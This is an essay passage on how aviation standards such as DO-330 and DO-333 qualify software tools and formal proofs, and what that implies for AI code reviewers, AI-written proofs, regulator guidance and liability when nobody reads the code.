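A companion document, DO-330, covers tools. *FTP 1055*, a paper by the aviation standards user group FAS, explains that a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215* (2013) says the committee behind the standards wanted to encourage such tools because machines can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. But the committee wanted evidence that a tool was at least as dependable as the manual work it replaced.

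How much evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. The levels below come from *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts both documents. Qualification level 1 is the strictest.

| Use of the tool | Software Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
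| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It does one check, and the developer uses the result to skip or reduce another | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It does one check and replaces only that check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A program that generates code belongs in the first row, and one that checks whether code follows the company's style rules belongs in the last. Even for the most critical software, a checking tool needs only level 4 or 5, because it can miss a fault but can't introduce one.

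At level 5, the developer writes down what the tool has to do in this project, reviews whether that is enough to justify dropping the manual check, and tests the tool in the setting where people will use it. Level 4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its design, and evidence that the tool matches the description. The survey *ESBMC* lists further requirements for qualifying the formal verification tool of the same name, including a statement of what the tool does and does not cover, a procedure for reporting anomalies, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version.

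A tool's qualification applies only to a particular use. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a developer can reuse a tool without requalifying it if the version, setting, requirements, qualification level and supporting records stay the same. If the tool changes, the developer has to work out which of the old evidence still holds.

### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, another companion document, lets developers use formal proof in place of some tests. Airbus had already done this for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M, but under the older standard it had to get the authorities to accept proof as an alternative method.

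Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, describe the process. An engineer writes the requirements for each small function as formulas that state what must be true before and after it runs. An engineer writes the function in C, and a proof tool then tries to show that the code satisfies the formulas. The proofs replace tests of individual functions.

With tests, developers also measure coverage to find gaps. Coverage tells them nothing about a proof, so DO-333 has four other activities:

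1. Developers show that they have proved every requirement, and justify every assumption behind the proofs.
2. They check that the requirements specify an output for every possible input.
3. They show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on.
4. They look for code that no requirement calls for, using a review or some other method that isn't formal.

At Airbus, people still reviewed the formulas and searched the source code for parts that could never run. They also tested the assembled program, because its higher-level requirements were in ordinary language, and analysed the compiler's output to check that it preserved what they had proved. Moy and Ledinot say the whole process took less effort than testing each function, particularly when the code changed later.

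Engineers at Dassault Aviation had been arguing by hand that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred conditions in flight-control software. In an experiment, one automated method proved about 85% of the conditions and another proved the rest. The proofs replaced human reasoning rather than testing, which the company had never used to check these conditions.

### An AI reviewer and a proof checker

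Suppose an aircraft company wants Claude Opus 5 to replace the engineer who checks Level A code against its requirements. If the model replaced only that check, it would apparently need just tool qualification level 5, and nobody would have to explain how it works internally.

The company would still have to specify what the model does. An engineer can't tell from the share of faults the model catches in a benchmark which kinds it will miss in a new program. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) says more generally that a machine-learning system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements.

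Updates are another difficulty, because a model's developer may replace it every few months and each replacement changes the tool. *ESBMC* (2026) raises the same concern about conventional research tools, which may need requalifying after each release that changes what they can do. The aircraft company could keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model and run it so that the same input always gives the same answer. That would make its mistakes repeatable, but the company still wouldn't know where they were.

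If the company used the model's approval to skip other checks, the model would need qualification at level 4. FAS's *FTP 1009* says that at levels 1 to 4, the tools used to develop or verify a tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, those tools might include much of the software used to train it.

Like the model, a human reviewer can't list the faults she will miss, and nobody requires her to. If a tool must be as dependable as the manual work, a company could try to show that it is by giving engineers and the model the same faulty code and comparing their results. A regulator might accept this one day, but DO-330 calls for evidence that a tool meets stated requirements, and a better average score doesn't provide it.

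A small proof checker fits these rules much better, because its job is easy to specify exactly and people can examine all of its code. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, studied a similar idea for a model checker, a complicated tool that searches a system's possible states for violations of a requirement. The model checker would write out a proof of its result, and developers would qualify only the simpler program that checked the proof. NASA's *DO-330 case studies* notes that formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, and describes a simulated qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. Because it was simulated, it doesn't show that a regulator would approve the tool.

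The same arrangement could work for proofs written by AI. According to EASA's conference paper, a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. An agent could therefore write a function and its proof without being qualified, as long as a qualified checker accepted the proof. But the checker verifies only the proof, so people would still have to do the other work that Airbus's engineers did, including reviewing the formulas.

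### What regulators have said about AI

Most recent aviation work on AI concerns systems that help fly aircraft or manage traffic, rather than AI that writes code. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that a second proposal was due in 2026.

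In June 2026 EASA (2026) also published draft guidance on more advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, and took comments until August. Industry groups are writing a standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, for aircraft products that contain AI. EUROCAE, the European body involved, had listed 30 June 2026 as the target date, but ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of the year. The slides also mention a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

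The consultancy JDA Solutions says in *BWB and AI* (2026) that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no rule covering aircraft designed with AI. It expects the FAA to hold such designs to existing safety requirements and not to accept them as a substitute for engineering judgement. This is one consultancy's reading, and it concerns aircraft design rather than code. Applying the same approach to AI-written code would mean judging it by the same evidence as human-written code.

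Medical device makers have more freedom to choose evidence about their tools. Their main quality standard, ISO 13485, became part of American regulation in February 2026. It requires manufacturers to validate the software in their quality systems before first use and, where appropriate, after changes, with effort that matches the risk. It has no equivalent of DO-330's five levels. A manufacturer could more easily make a case for an AI reviewer by testing it on faults from earlier devices, but would have to defend that choice to inspectors.

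### Liability when nobody has read the code

Most software needs no regulator's approval, so the law gets involved mainly after something goes wrong. Stanford Law School's analysis of StrongDM, whose agents write and check code that people don't read, argues that product liability, professional licensing and warranties all assume that somebody looked at the work. The analysis raises the question of who would be liable if a subtle error in StrongDM's software let an intruder into a customer's systems: the three engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model, or the company that sold the product.

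It also describes two problems for customers. StrongDM could truthfully tell a buyer that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it against copies of the buyer's services, but buyers and auditors have no accepted way to judge whether that is good enough. Software contracts also still contain the same "as is" disclaimers that vendors used when engineers read every line. A confident vendor could instead offer a warranty based on its test results, but according to the analysis, nobody has done this, partly because insurers have no category for such software.

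In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive partly settles who is liable. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and according to the law blog Inside Privacy, it covers software and AI. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just because nobody read the code. But the directive gives rights to individuals, so it wouldn't compensate StrongDM's business customers for their own losses. Compensation for those would still depend mostly on contracts.

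The directive could also affect what evidence companies keep. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* says the directive gives claimants access to evidence and, in some circumstances, lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Test records and proofs would help a manufacturer trying to rebut those presumptions, while the signature of somebody who never read the code would probably help very little.

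Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December, so software already on sale may fall outside it. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of the member states had published draft laws. If a country misses the deadline, its old law will probably still apply to private companies for a while, because a directive generally doesn't bind them until it becomes national law.

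### A person who only signs

A person who approves software may contribute information or only take responsibility. The receptionist who knows when the interpreter leaves contributes information that improves the software. A manager who signs whatever the tools have approved takes responsibility for what the company releases without changing it.

A company can test whether a reviewer catches faults that its tools miss by mixing 100 faulty changes the tools had approved with ordinary ones and counting how many of the faulty ones she stops. If she stops 30, her review is a useful check, but if she stops none, she is only taking responsibility for the changes, even if she believes she is checking them.

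A person whose only job is to take responsibility can still be useful. People who will be blamed for a failure may insist on better tests long before they are asked to sign off. After a failure, customers need somebody with the authority to withdraw the product and explain what happened. Such a person can also act on information that no tool was set up to receive, as the people who discounted the Thule alarm did. If nobody has to understand the system, people may lose the skill to repair it, which the Stanford analysis identifies as the greatest risk of StrongDM's method.

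However, a signature may mislead customers into assuming that the signer has read the code, and colleagues may check less carefully because they expect her to catch mistakes. It is also unfair to blame someone who had neither the time nor the knowledge to find the fault. According to EASA's conference paper, a human "in the loop" needs a workable role, with training and the ability to override the system. The law can also hold the company liable without a signature on every change.

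Aviation's rules suggest a better approach, in which people take responsibility for the decision to rely on a tool when their company qualifies it, and don't have to approve each result afterwards. They can examine what the tool covers and what it was tested on, which is realistic even if agents produce thousands of changes a day. For a language model that reviews code, though, they would first need a much clearer account of what it misses.
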